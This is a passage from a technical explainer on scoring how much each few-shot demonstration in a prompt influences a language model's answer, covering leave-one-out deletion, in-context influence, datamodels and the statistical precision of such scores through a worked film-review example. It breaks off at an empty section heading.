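# Attributing in-context learning predictions to individual few-shot demonstrations

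## What does it mean to attribute an answer to one demonstration?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights. For example, a user who wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative can paste in a few labeled reviews, add a new one, and let the model fill in the missing label. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, gave the practice its name. The paper's terms for different prompts are also still used. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no solved examples, a one-shot prompt has one example, and a few-shot prompt has several. For GPT-3, "several" usually meant 10 to 100, the number that fit in its window of 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

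Each solved example in the prompt is a demonstration. Attributing an answer to the demonstrations means giving each one a number for how much it influenced the answer. A user could use these numbers to keep the good demonstrations, remove the bad ones, or find one that an attacker inserted. But influence can be defined in several ways, and these definitions can give different numbers even for a prompt with three demonstrations.

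### A prompt and its parts

Here is a small sentiment task:

```
Decide whether each review is Positive or Negative.

Warm and funny throughout. → Positive
Funny and warm all the way. → Positive
A joy from start to finish. → Negative
Wonderful cast. →
```

The top line is the instruction. The three labeled reviews are the demonstrations, referred to here as A, B and C in that order. The last line is the query, the new input the model must answer. A and B are near copies of each other, and C is deliberately mislabeled. The prompt also has a format (a review, an arrow and a label word on each line) and an order. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) lists format, examples and order as the three components of a prompt, and counts any task description as part of the format.

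A language model outputs a probability for every token that could come next, so one can read off its answer by comparing the probability of "Positive" with that of "Negative" and taking the larger. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, write this out for the general case. Slightly simplified, with a set Y of candidate answers, an instruction I, demonstrations z₁ to zₖ and a query x, the predicted answer is

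ŷ = argmax over y in Y of P(y | I, z₁, …, zₖ, x).

The unit to score is a whole demonstration zᵢ, review and label together, though the mathematics also allows other units. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024), which traces a model's statements back to material in its prompt, chooses the unit to suit the application, from a document down to a word. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) starts from single tokens and notes that its technique extends to any grouping of them.

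The whole demonstration is the easy choice of unit to score, because a user can delete line B or swap it for a better line. Deleting only the word "Positive" from line B leaves an arrow with no label after it, which breaks the format and so tests something else. *DETAIL* (2024), which proposes a way to score demonstrations from a model's internal states, adds that token-level methods miss the context that each demonstration carries as a unit. Summing token scores for each demonstration can also hide harm. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a method that sets every negative token score to zero before summing, so a demonstration as harmful as C can never score below zero.

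### Demonstrations as training data

Most of the methods descend from an older problem, that of finding which training examples made a trained model behave as it does. *DETAIL* makes the analogy explicit, saying that each demonstration can count as a "training data point". The direct method for the older problem is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the results, but this takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, note that such studies can require training hundreds of thousands of models.

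Retraining takes much less computation when the training examples are demonstrations in a prompt. As Nguyen and Wong observe, "training" on a subset of the demonstrations reduces to prompting with that subset. To "retrain" without C, one deletes its line from the prompt and runs the model again. For one query, this takes a single forward pass (one run of the input through the network) and requires only the model's outputs, not gradients.

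The analogy between demonstrations and training data is imperfect. Order matters more in a prompt than it usually does in ordinary training data. Demonstrations also don't change the model's weights, so methods that track weight changes don't apply. Nor is it clear that a model learns from demonstrations the way a classifier learns from data. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reported that random labels reduced the performance of the models of the time very little, but Chang and Jia (2022) disputed this finding in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*. The deletion test still applies however the model uses a demonstration, because it only requires removing the demonstration and observing how the output changes.

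### The value function

To compare prompts, we need a number for each one. The value function v(S) measures how well, or with what probability, the model answers when the prompt contains a set of demonstrations S. The baseline v(none) is the value of a prompt with only the instruction. *DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) also starts its calculation from this baseline.

The experimenter chooses what v measures. Nguyen and Wong use accuracy. They put S in front of each of 200 validation questions and count the right answers. Accuracy is usually what an engineer cares about, but it is coarse. On 200 questions it changes in steps of half a percentage point, and on a single question it can only be 0 or 1.

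For a single query, the probability of the right answer is more sensitive. *Se^2* (2024) divides the likelihood of the right label by the total over all labels, which removes the effect of any probability the model assigns to other words. Chang and Jia instead use a margin, the logit (raw output score) of the right label minus the highest logit among the wrong labels. The margin is positive exactly when the model is right.

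Cohen-Wang and colleagues instead measure the probability of the response that the model actually gave, right or wrong. A high score marks a demonstration as helpful if v is computed from the correct answer, but only as responsible for the response if v is computed from the model's own output. In the second case, when the response is wrong, the demonstration most responsible for the error gets the highest score.

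The value of v can also vary between runs, because many systems sample their output and can give different answers to the same prompt. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out in *llmSHAP* that the guarantees behind Shapley values, a popular family of scores, assume deterministic inference. Reading the label probabilities directly avoids this sampling. That is harder with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, so one would have to average over many runs.

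The notation v(S) also omits the order of the demonstrations, because S is a set and a prompt is a sequence. Demonstrations A, B and C can be arranged into six different prompts, and accuracy can vary widely with the order. Zhao and colleagues moved the accuracy of a small GPT-3 model from 54.3% to 93.4% just by reordering four demonstrations. So v(S) has no definite value until one either fixes an order or averages over orders. Counting every subset, three demonstrations give 8 possible sets but 16 possible prompts. With ten, the full set alone has 3,628,800 orders, so in practice researchers sample, as Xie and colleagues do by drawing random permutations. Chang and Jia, in one of their two methods, fit a separate weight for each example at each position and then combine the positions.

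Scores for individual demonstrations divide up the gap between v(S) and v(none), so it helps to measure that gap first. It varies a lot by model and task. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026), models had to infer a hidden grid from a random walk over fruit names and then make a move on it. Demonstrations from other grids improved prediction on nine models from seven families. *FewMMBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, found only marginal gains for instruction-tuned models, often within experimental noise.

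The gap can also be negative, in which case attribution divides the harm among the demonstrations. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), one worked solution in the prompt cut reasoning models' accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, by roughly 6–16%, and three cut it by up to 35%.

### Which demonstration mattered?

Back to the film reviews. Let v be the probability of "Positive", the right label for the query, averaged over orders. The values are invented:

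| Demonstrations in the prompt | v |
|---|---|
| none | 0.50 |
| A | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 |
| A, B | 0.80 |
| A, C | 0.70 |
| B, C | 0.70 |
| A, B, C | 0.70 |

With all three demonstrations in the prompt, the model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.70. Which demonstration mattered?

C is the easy case because, on this scale, it does the same harm whichever other demonstrations are in the prompt. Adding C to the bare instruction, to A, to B, or to A and B together lowers v by 0.10 each time.

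The effect of A depends on whether B is in the prompt. Without B, adding A raises v by 0.30, from 0.50 to 0.80 when the prompt is only the bare instruction and from 0.40 to 0.70 when it also holds C. When B is already present, adding A leaves v unchanged, at 0.80 without C and 0.70 with it. So "how much did A matter?" has two correct answers, 0.30 and 0, depending on which prompt A is added to. The same is true of B. Deleting either one from the full prompt leaves v at 0.70, but deleting both lowers it to 0.40, so the single deletions don't show that neither mattered.

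A similar dependence on the other demonstrations appears inside real networks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied the "function vector", an internal direction that carries the task from the demonstrations to the query. Working mostly with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, they found that a weighted sum of one vector per demonstration reproduces the full function vector quite well, accounting for at least 87.5% of its variance on average. However, the weights can shift substantially when the demonstrations can affect one another's representations. Even a perfect sum of vectors would not make the probabilities add up, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and two nearly identical demonstrations can both push it towards that limit.

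One could object that the answer is only the predicted word, in which case no single demonstration mattered. "Positive" still scores highest when A, B or C is removed alone, at 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80 respectively. The answer changes to "Negative" only when A and B are removed together.

The scale also matters, even for C, which always lowers the probability by 0.10. C lowers the log-probability by 0.22 alone and by 0.13 beside A, so it looks worse alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues prefer the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), because a probability is limited to the range from 0 to 1, which makes it a poor target for a linear fit. C lowers the log-odds by 0.41 alone and by 0.54 beside A, so on this scale it looks worse beside A, even though the model's outputs are the same.

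All of these numbers are per-query attributions, meaning that they score a demonstration's effect on the answer to one query. *DETAIL* aims to produce scores of this kind. If the query were "The jokes fall flat", C might well help, because its label is "Negative". Task-level attribution, which Nguyen and Wong use, averages the effect over a set of validation queries. A demonstration that helps on half of the queries and hurts equally on the other half then scores zero, even though it influenced every answer.

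The choice of which other demonstrations appear with A is separate from the choice of queries. To explain an answer in one particular prompt, we keep the other demonstrations fixed and measure what A changes, which here is nothing. To measure how useful A is in general, we have to consider the range of prompts in which A might appear, and A will look valuable if few of them contain a near copy such as B. The two choices can be combined freely. For instance, we could delete A from one fixed prompt and average over 200 queries, or keep one query and vary the other demonstrations. Someone debugging a wrong answer needs the exact original prompt, while the average is more useful for building a library of reusable examples.

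Support and similarity are also easy to mistake for attribution. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a statement from sources that support it. B clearly supports "Positive", but deleting it from the full prompt changes nothing. Similarity to the query is a familiar measure because many systems already use it to choose demonstrations. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) warns that similarity may not reflect a demonstration's usefulness for the prediction, and the general formula it gives for such retrieval shows one reason. The formula compares the query with the demonstration's input and leaves out the label, so C would get the same score with the wrong label as with the right one.

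## What does removing one demonstration show?

The leave-one-out score of a demonstration is the change in the value function when one deletes that demonstration and keeps the rest of the prompt as it was. For a demonstration zᵢ in a prompt with demonstrations S,

LOO(zᵢ) = v(S) − v(S without zᵢ).

A positive score means that the demonstration helped in that prompt, and a negative score means that it hurt. With all three film reviews v is 0.70, so the scores are:

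| Deleted | v of the remaining prompt | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0 |
| C | 0.80 | −0.10 |

The mislabeled C gets the lowest score, which is why people also use leave-one-out to look for wrong labels. But A and B each get zero, even though the model would answer "Negative" if both were removed.

Leaving out one example to measure its influence is an older idea than language models. Covert and Lee (2022), in the lecture slides *Instance explanations*, relate it to Cook's distance, which measures how much a linear regression's predictions change when one data point is left out. One can calculate this from the original fit, using the point's error and its leverage (how strongly its label affects its own prediction). No such exact formula exists for a prompt, so one has to run the model again without the demonstration. Covert and Lee also list as a drawback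 that removing single examples may not measure their influence properly.

### Redundant and complementary demonstrations

A and B each score zero because they are near copies of each other, but deleting both has an effect of 0.30.

Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured this failure in long documents, where a sentence often repeats a number from a chart. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, covered the annotated location of the fact, and then covered every location they had found. When the input contained a copy of the fact, 41–56% of the correct answers across four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, stayed correct after the first step but not after the second. Removing only the annotated passage would have made it look unnecessary in all of those cases. The samples were small, at 25 to 32 questions per model, and the questions were chosen because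 they had copies, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is. The effect looks real, since covering random lines of the same area changed far fewer answers.

Demonstrations are probably more redundant than passages in a report, because each one shows the same task in the same format. If a prompt has twenty demonstrations, deleting one leaves nineteen that show the model what to do. Every demonstration's score can then be close to zero, even if the model would fail the task without any demonstrations.

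A demonstration can also duplicate information the model learned in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* points out that a passage which supports the answer can score near zero for this reason. So a score near zero can mean that the demonstration is irrelevant, that another one duplicates it, or that the model had already learned the same information.

In *AttriBoT*, a paper on faster leave-one-out tests, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) strongly recommend removing duplicate demonstrations from in-context learning prompts before testing. With B gone, A's score rises to 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. However, this score is for a different prompt from the one that produced the answer. Paraphrases like A and B are also harder to spot than exact copies.

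The opposite error occurs when demonstrations work only in combination. Suppose the task is to infer a rule of arithmetic, and the query is "5, 3 →":

```
2, 2 → 4
3, 0 → 3
5, 3 →
```

The first demonstration fits both addition and multiplication. The second fits both addition and subtraction. Of these rules, only addition fits both demonstrations, so the answer is 8. Suppose the model gives "8" a probability of 0.50 with neither demonstration or with just one, and 0.90 with both. Deleting either one lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.50, so each gets a score of 0.40. The two scores add up to 0.80, but the demonstrations together raise the probability by only 0.40.

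One can detect both errors by deleting the pair together and comparing the joint effect with the sum of the single scores. For A and B, the joint effect (0.30) is larger than the sum (0), which indicates that they overlap. For the arithmetic pair, the joint effect (0.40) is smaller than the sum (0.80), which indicates that each depends on the other. Real prompts can contain both patterns. *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for dividing credit among the sources of a generated search answer, starts from the observation that retrieved sources both overlap and complement each other.

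### The choice of output scale

The scores so far are differences in probability, and another scale can rank the same deletions differently. In a task with two labels, deleting a demonstration might lower the probability of the right label from 0.90 to 0.60 for one query, and the model would still answer correctly. For another query, a deletion might lower it only from 0.60 to 0.40, but the model would then give the wrong label.

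| Value function | Score for 0.90 → 0.60 | Score for 0.60 → 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer (1 or 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Log-probability | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Log-odds | 1.79 | 0.81 |

The second deletion is the important one if we measure correctness, but the first has the larger effect on probability and log-odds. The two have equal effects on log-probability because each cuts the probability by a third.

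Users see whether the model's answer is correct. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* argues for measuring correctness because likelihood only measures a model's confidence in its tokens, whereas a correct answer shows that the model can apply the knowledge. But on a single query, removing one demonstration usually leaves the answer unchanged, so correctness can't rank the demonstrations.

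Log-odds magnifies changes in probability near 0 and 1, sometimes too much. A drop from 0.999 to 0.990 changes the log-odds by 2.31, more than a drop from 0.90 to 0.60 does, though hardly anyone would care about it. Log-probability, which Liu and colleagues use, is convenient for long answers because the log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

When the model can output other words, one also has to choose which alternative to compare the prediction with. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) explains why a model predicts one word instead of another specified word. For the film reviews, the matching value function would be the log of P(Positive)/P(Negative). If deleting a demonstration moves some probability from "Positive" to "Good", P(Positive) falls, although the model may be no closer to calling the review negative.

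No scale is right for every purpose. Reporting the probabilities before and after the deletion is safest, because in a two-label task every score in the table can be computed from them.

### How far the result carries

If one can read a model's probabilities directly, a leave-one-out score measures exactly how they change when one demonstration is removed from a particular prompt. Few explanations of a language model's behavior have evidence this solid, but the result applies only to that model and that prompt.

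The effect of removing one demonstration depends on the order of the prompt. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024) showed how order matters using Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model, and a set of documents about tennis. Asked for the best of three players, the model answered "Roger Federer", and every combination of documents that led to this answer included one that ranked players by match wins. Moving that document from first to second place in the prompt changed the answer to "Novak Djokovic", even though no document was removed. Deleting a demonstration also moves all the later ones forward, so part of its score can come from their new positions. Replacing or relabeling the demonstration would avoid that shift, but it measures a different change.

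The score also applies only to the model version it was computed on. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* compared AttriBoT's rankings of the same passages before and after fine-tuning the model. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement was only 0.36 on a measure that gives most weight to the top ranks and equals 1 for identical rankings.

Sampling adds noise when one can observe only the model's answers. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol, given identical inputs, switched between right and wrong on 3% of their control questions. If an answer flips when a demonstration is removed, the flip is therefore weak evidence that the demonstration mattered unless it recurs over repeated runs.

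Claims about other prompts need other tests. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) looks for rules that link the presence of sources to the output, such as a medical system always recommending an unsafe treatment when its prompt includes a certain document. Establishing such a rule requires knowing the output across the combinations of sources. C's constant effect of −0.10 in the film reviews is such a rule, but C's leave-one-out score covers only one of the four cases.

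### The cost, and how to reduce it

Leave-one-out runs the model once with the full prompt and once for each deleted demonstration, so n demonstrations take n+1 runs per query. With ten demonstrations, 200 queries take 2,200 runs. *DETAIL*, the method that works from a model's internal states, argues against repeated queries because people often use in-context learning in real time.

Reusing stored results can save some of this work without changing the scores. At each layer, a transformer (the type of network behind these models) computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, which it uses when processing later tokens. These vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it. Deleting B from the prompt therefore doesn't affect the keys and values for the instruction and A, so the model can reuse them. It has to process C and the query again because it computed their keys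 and values with B in the prompt.

The saving therefore depends on the deleted demonstration's position. Deleting A means processing B and C again, deleting B means processing only C again, and deleting C leaves only the query to process. This reduces the total from six demonstrations to three. For n demonstrations of equal length, the total falls from n(n−1) to n(n−1)/2. Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 times, against 2 in theory, with tiny differences in the scores from rounding. Because the query comes last, someone with many queries can save more by storing each of the n+1 versions of the demonstrations once and reusing it for every query.

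AttriBoT combines this caching with approximations that do change the scores. Hierarchical removal first scores whole groups of sentences, such as paragraphs, by deleting each group in turn, and keeps only the highest-scoring groups. It then deletes sentences one at a time from the shortened text. If the number of groups kept is fixed, the speed-up for long inputs approaches the number of sentences per group. The method relies on the effect of deleting a paragraph being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs.

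A and B violate that assumption. If they are in the same group, that group scores 0.30 and the method keeps them, but each scores 0 again in the second round. If A is grouped with C instead, deleting that group raises v to 0.80, so the group scores −0.10. B alone scores 0, so neither group looks worth keeping.

AttriBoT can also use a smaller proxy model from the same family. The large model generates the response, and the small one measures how much each deletion lowers the likelihood of that response. On HotpotQA, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores correlated at 0.94 with the 70B model's, and a 1-billion-parameter model's at 0.88. A more conservative variant uses the proxy only to discard low-scoring passages, then scores the rest with the large model. When Liu and colleagues kept the 8B model's top ten sentences, they retained 85% of those with unusually high scores under the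 70B model. Proxies from a different model family did somewhat worse.

Altogether, Liu and colleagues report speed-ups of more than 300 times. At that speed, agreement with human annotations of the important sentences fell by only 10% compared with exact leave-one-out. They also found that AttriBoT came closer than ContextCite to the large model's exact leave-one-out scores, with far less computation. That comparison favors AttriBoT, however, because ContextCite estimates effects over many random deletions.

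All of these results come from context passages, not demonstrations. The tests used three question-answering datasets and measured how well each method found the few most important sentences or paragraphs, out of an average of about 40 to 50 per question. Liu and colleagues expect question answering to be a reliable guide to other settings. That may not hold for few-shot prompts, where many similar examples could share influence and a small model may react differently from a large one to a wrong label such as C's.

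Even when the context is made up of passages, the top-ranked passage can leave out much of what the model used. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tested AttriBoT on Llama 3 8B by counting correct answers. Taking out the top passage removed 38% of the accuracy the model had gained from the full context, and giving it only that passage recovered just 25%.

### Removing groups

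The leave-one-out formula also works for a group, using the difference in v when all of its members are deleted together. Choosing the groups is difficult because their number grows quickly. Three demonstrations have 7 possible groups, ten have 1,023, and twenty have more than a million.

If demonstrations may be redundant, one can look for near copies and delete each cluster together. Yuan and colleagues did this for documents, using a model to find other passages that state the same fact. On three models, covering the detected copies along with the original closed 78% of the gap between covering one location and covering all the annotated ones. Covering the same amount of unrelated text instead of the copies made little difference.

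One can also search for the smallest group whose removal changes the answer. Rorseth and colleagues remove single sources first, then pairs, then larger combinations, and stop when the answer changes or the budget runs out. Within each size, they start with the sources that look most relevant by the model's attention or the search engine's ranking. For the film reviews, the smallest such group is A and B, the two demonstrations that scored zero under leave-one-out.

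Rorseth and colleagues also search in the other direction, for the fewest sources that, when added to the empty prompt, change its answer to the one being explained. For a question about how many times Djokovic had won a yearly award, their tool identified five documents, one for each win.

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, studied the same problem for ordinary training data, where there are too many groups to try them all. They estimated the effect of removing each example, then added up the largest estimates until the total was enough to flip the prediction. A second version updated the estimates and looked for a smaller set. With logistic regression, a simple classifier, the second version found a set for about 80% of movie reviews but only about 10% of graded essays. Adding up leave-one-out scores would fail in the film-review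 example, because the scores for A and B sum to zero. With ten or fewer demonstrations, though, it is usually practical to test the groups directly.

The size of the smallest group of examples whose removal flips a prediction is a rough measure of how fragile that prediction is. Yang and colleagues found that this size correlates with the predicted probability but adds information, since removing a few examples could flip some quite confident predictions. In one case, a single training review caused a wrong label, and it resembled the test review only superficially. Several different groups can each flip the same prediction, so finding one does not mean that the prediction depended on those examples alone.

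## What does a demonstration do on average across many prompts?

A leave-one-out score describes one demonstration in one prompt. To measure how useful a demonstration is in general, researchers can run many random prompts and average the results.

### In-context influence

Nguyen and Wong did this in 2023 with a score that they call in-context influence. It takes four steps:

1. Draw k demonstrations at random from a pool of labeled candidates and put them in a prompt.
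2. Measure the prompt's accuracy on a set of validation questions.
3. Repeat with new random draws until every candidate has appeared in many prompts.
4. For each candidate, take the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it and subtract the average accuracy of the prompts that don't.

Suppose the pool is the three film reviews A, B and C, and k is 2. The three possible prompts have values of 0.80 (A and B), 0.70 (A and C) and 0.70 (B and C). These values are probabilities for one query, not accuracies, but the arithmetic is the same.

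| Candidate | Average with it | Average without it | In-context influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

A and B, which both scored zero under leave-one-out in the full prompt, now have positive scores. But A's score of 0.05 is much less than the 0.30 that A adds to the bare instruction, because every prompt has exactly two demonstrations, so a prompt without A has another demonstration in its place. Replacing B with A changes nothing, and replacing C with A raises v by 0.10, for an average of 0.05.

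In-context influence compares a demonstration with the other candidates, and the scores add up to zero if every candidate appears equally often. Even in a pool where every demonstration helps, some will get negative scores. A negative score means that a demonstration is worse than the typical alternative, not necessarily worse than no demonstration.

Nguyen and Wong also balanced the labels in each prompt, so a demonstration's replacement usually had the same label. This keeps an excess of one label from skewing the results, but it also means the scores can't show whether, say, positive reviews make better demonstrations than negative ones.

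The scores also depend on k. With one demonstration per prompt, A would score 0.20 and C would score −0.40. Nguyen and Wong used as many demonstrations as fit in the models' context windows, from 10 for a task with long passages to 52 for short science questions.

### Conditional accuracy

In 2022, Chang and Jia independently used a simpler score, conditional accuracy, which is the average accuracy of the prompts that contain a given demonstration, with nothing subtracted. For the film reviews, it is 0.75 for A and B and 0.70 for C.

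The two scores are closely related. Suppose there are M prompts, of which N contain a certain demonstration. Let c be the average accuracy of those N prompts, t the average of the other M − N, and m the average of all M. The total over all prompts is then

M·m = N·c + (M − N)·t.

Solving for t and subtracting it from c gives

in-context influence = c − t = M/(M − N) × (c − m).

For A, this is 3/1 × (0.75 − 0.733), or 0.05, as before. If every demonstration appears in the same number of prompts, M/(M − N) and m are the same for all of them, so in-context influence and conditional accuracy rank them in the same order.

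With random draws, some demonstrations appear slightly more often than others, but this rarely affects their ranking. In a sample of M = 231 prompts, the factor M/(M − N) is 1.12 for a demonstration that appears N = 25 times and 1.18 for one that appears 35 times, so only demonstrations with similar scores can swap ranks.

Chang and Jia derive the same relationship in an appendix, where they present c − t as a form of Shapley value. The last line of their derivation adds the overall mean instead of subtracting it, but this error doesn't affect the ranking because the mean is the same for every demonstration.

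### Datamodels

A datamodel is a linear model that predicts performance from which demonstrations are in the prompt. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels in 2022 for ordinary training data, and both pairs of researchers adapted them to prompts. The version that Nguyen and Wong used predicts the accuracy of a prompt as

v̂(S) = θ₀ + θ₁s₁ + … + θₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is 1 if demonstration i is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The weight θᵢ serves as that demonstration's score.

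The weights minimize the squared prediction error plus an L1 penalty, λ(|θ₁| + … + |θₙ|), with λ = 0.0001. The penalty pulls weights toward zero and can set small ones to exactly zero. A constraint like this is needed because there can be fewer prompts than candidates. With 400 candidates and 52 demonstrations per prompt, about 231 prompts are enough for each candidate to appear 30 times, and many different sets of 400 weights would fit 231 results perfectly.

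If performance were a sum of separate effects, a demonstration's in-context influence over all possible prompts would equal its weight minus the average weight of the other candidates. In the film-review example, the three two-demonstration prompts imply that C's weight is 0.10 below the weights of A and B. If we set the weights of A and B to 0 and C's to −0.10, the average weight of B and C is −0.05, so A's influence is 0 − (−0.05) = 0.05.

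In this additive case, the two methods rank candidates identically, given enough prompts. With fewer prompts, regression has an advantage in principle. A weak demonstration may appear by chance in prompts with several strong ones, which inflates its average, whereas regression can attribute the increase to the strong ones. In practice, Nguyen and Wong found the two methods about equally good for choosing demonstrations.

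Chang and Jia fit a separate datamodel for each validation question to predict the margin of the right label instead of accuracy. They gave each candidate a weight for each position in the prompt, so 1,000 candidates and four positions required 4,000 weights per question. A candidate's final score is the number of its positive weights across all questions and positions. This treats a tiny positive weight the same as a large one, but they found that it worked better than averaging the weights.

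The datamodels were tested on 5,000 new prompts with combinations of demonstrations that had not been used to fit them. Across five tasks and two models, GPT-J 6B and OPT 13B, the predicted and actual margins had average correlations of 0.84 to 0.96.

Chang and Jia first fitted shared weights, then refined them separately for each sequence of labels, such as positive, negative, negative, positive, which gave a two-label task with four demonstrations 16 sets of datamodels. This refinement made the predictions more accurate, so the high correlations partly reflect an adjustment that a single linear model per question can't make.

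Nguyen and Wong used no position terms and also found strong linear trends on held-out prompts. In a later unpublished preprint, they moved from task-level to per-query attribution by fitting a datamodel to the margin on each query. For Mistral 7B, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation of 0.92 on unseen sets of demonstrations. The predictions were less accurate for prompts shorter than those used for fitting. For Llama 2 13B on one task, accuracy dropped suddenly at around 16 demonstrations, so applying the weights to prompts of a different length is risky.

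### What a linear model leaves out

A linear model gives each demonstration the same effect in every prompt that includes it. Fitting the model without a penalty to all eight subsets of the film reviews gives weights of 0.15 for A, 0.15 for B and −0.10 for C, with θ₀ equal to 0.575.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Actual v | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.725 |
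| B | 0.80 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.875 |
| A, C | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| B, C | 0.70 | 0.625 |
| A, B, C | 0.70 | 0.775 |

Every prediction is off by 0.075. C's weight is right because its effect is constant, but the weights of A and B are halfway between their two possible effects, 0.30 and 0. The predictions still have a correlation of 0.84 with the actual values, so the correlation can be this high even when the model completely fails to capture that A and B are near copies.

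Linear weights can also hide an effect entirely. If two demonstrations each raise v by 0.30 alone but cancel out together, both get a weight of zero.

The weights also depend on how often other demonstrations appear. *Datamodel-Based Data Selection for Nonlinear Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2025), a control-engineering paper, derives this for data points that each enter a sample independently with the same probability. A data point's weight is then its average marginal effect, which generally changes with that probability. If each film review has a probability α of being in the prompt, A's weight is 0.30 × (1 − α), which is 0.27 when α is 10%, 0.15 when it is 50%, and 0.03 when it is 90%. Each value is a correct average over a different mixture of prompts.

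Adding a term for A and B together, with a weight of −0.30, would make the film-review predictions exact. However, 400 candidates have 79,800 pairs, and the data contain very little information about most of them. In 1,200 random prompts of ten demonstrations, a given pair appears together less than once on average. Even in Chang and Jia's largest samples, with 100,000 prompts of four drawn from 1,000 candidates, the average is only 1.2. Two near copies in a large pool rarely appear in the same prompt, so both will get high scores if either one is useful.

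In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) tried to capture interactions between demonstrations without listing every pair. Their kernel model predicts a prompt's result from the results of sampled prompts, giving the most weight to those with similar sets of demonstrations. They tested it on Qwen3-8B with four demonstrations per prompt. On a coin-flip reasoning task, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.54, compared with 0.43 for a linear model. On film reviews it rose only from 0.33 to 0.37, a gain smaller than the linear model's standard deviation across five runs.

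A kernel model has no single weight for each demonstration, so Zhang and colleagues score each one by averaging the model's predictions over random sets that contain it. This is the same calculation as conditional accuracy, but with predicted results instead of measured ones, so the score again doesn't show which others a demonstration works well with.

Their correlations for linear models are far below Chang and Jia's. The two papers use different tasks, measures of correlation and fitting procedures, so the gap doesn't show that newer models are less linear.

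### How precise are the averages?

A score can be wrong even if the linear model is right, because each average comes from a limited number of prompts. Nguyen and Wong used 400 candidates and 200 validation questions for almost every task, with each candidate appearing at least 30 times on average. Reaching an average of 30 appearances takes between 231 prompts (with 52 demonstrations each) and 1,200 prompts (with ten each).

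Suppose the accuracy of random prompts has a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of an average over 30 prompts, meaning its typical distance from the true value, is then 0.05/√30, or about 0.009. The average over the prompts without the demonstration adds little error because there are at least 200 of them.

Nguyen and Wong present three demonstrations as harmful for LLaMA 7B, with scores of about −0.002, −0.006 and −0.007. All three scores are less than one standard error from zero. One of the demonstrations has the wrong label for a question about whether "tea" has the same sense in two sentences. It may well be harmful, but under this assumption its score is weak evidence of that. Other scores in the appendix are further from zero, ranging from −0.022 to 0.031.

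Picking out the highest and lowest scores makes the problem worse. With a standard error of 0.009, the highest of 400 scores would be around 0.027 on average even if no demonstration had any effect. The later preprint by Nguyen and Wong is more vulnerable to this because it aimed for only about ten appearances for each of 1,500 candidates. For a trivia question whose answer was William Shakespeare, the top-scoring demonstration was a question about the nickname of the British politician Lord Levy, and it ranked 700th by similarity to the Shakespeare question. The preprint presents this as influence selecting an example with a less obvious relationship to the question, but the high score could also be due to chance.

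The assumed standard deviation of 0.05 falls within the ranges Chang and Jia measured for random prompts. With three or four demonstrations, the standard deviation was 3.6 to 14 percentage points. With 8 to 24 demonstrations, which is closer to Nguyen and Wong's prompts, it was 1.8 to 8.2 points for GPT-J. At those values, the standard error for 30 appearances would be between 0.003 and 0.015, depending on the task.

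0.05 is probably too high for at least one task. Nguyen and Wong list a demonstration from PIQA, a test of physical common sense, with a score of −0.0013, and place it in the bottom fifth of the candidates. If the standard error were 0.009, chance alone would put more than 40% of the scores below −0.0013. So either PIQA accuracy varied by only about one point between prompts, or the candidates appeared far more than 30 times. The first explanation seems likelier, since accuracy on PIQA barely changed with the choice of demonstrations. In that case, both the error and the real effects are small.

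Measuring the error for each task would be better than assuming it. One way is to split the prompts into halves, score every candidate separately on each half, and see how well the scores agree.

Running more prompts doesn't remove all the uncertainty, because every prompt is tested on the same 200 validation questions. A question that is hard for every prompt doesn't affect the comparison. But a demonstration that happens to help with several of those questions gets a high score no matter how many prompts are run, and it may not help with new questions.

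### The cost of more prompts

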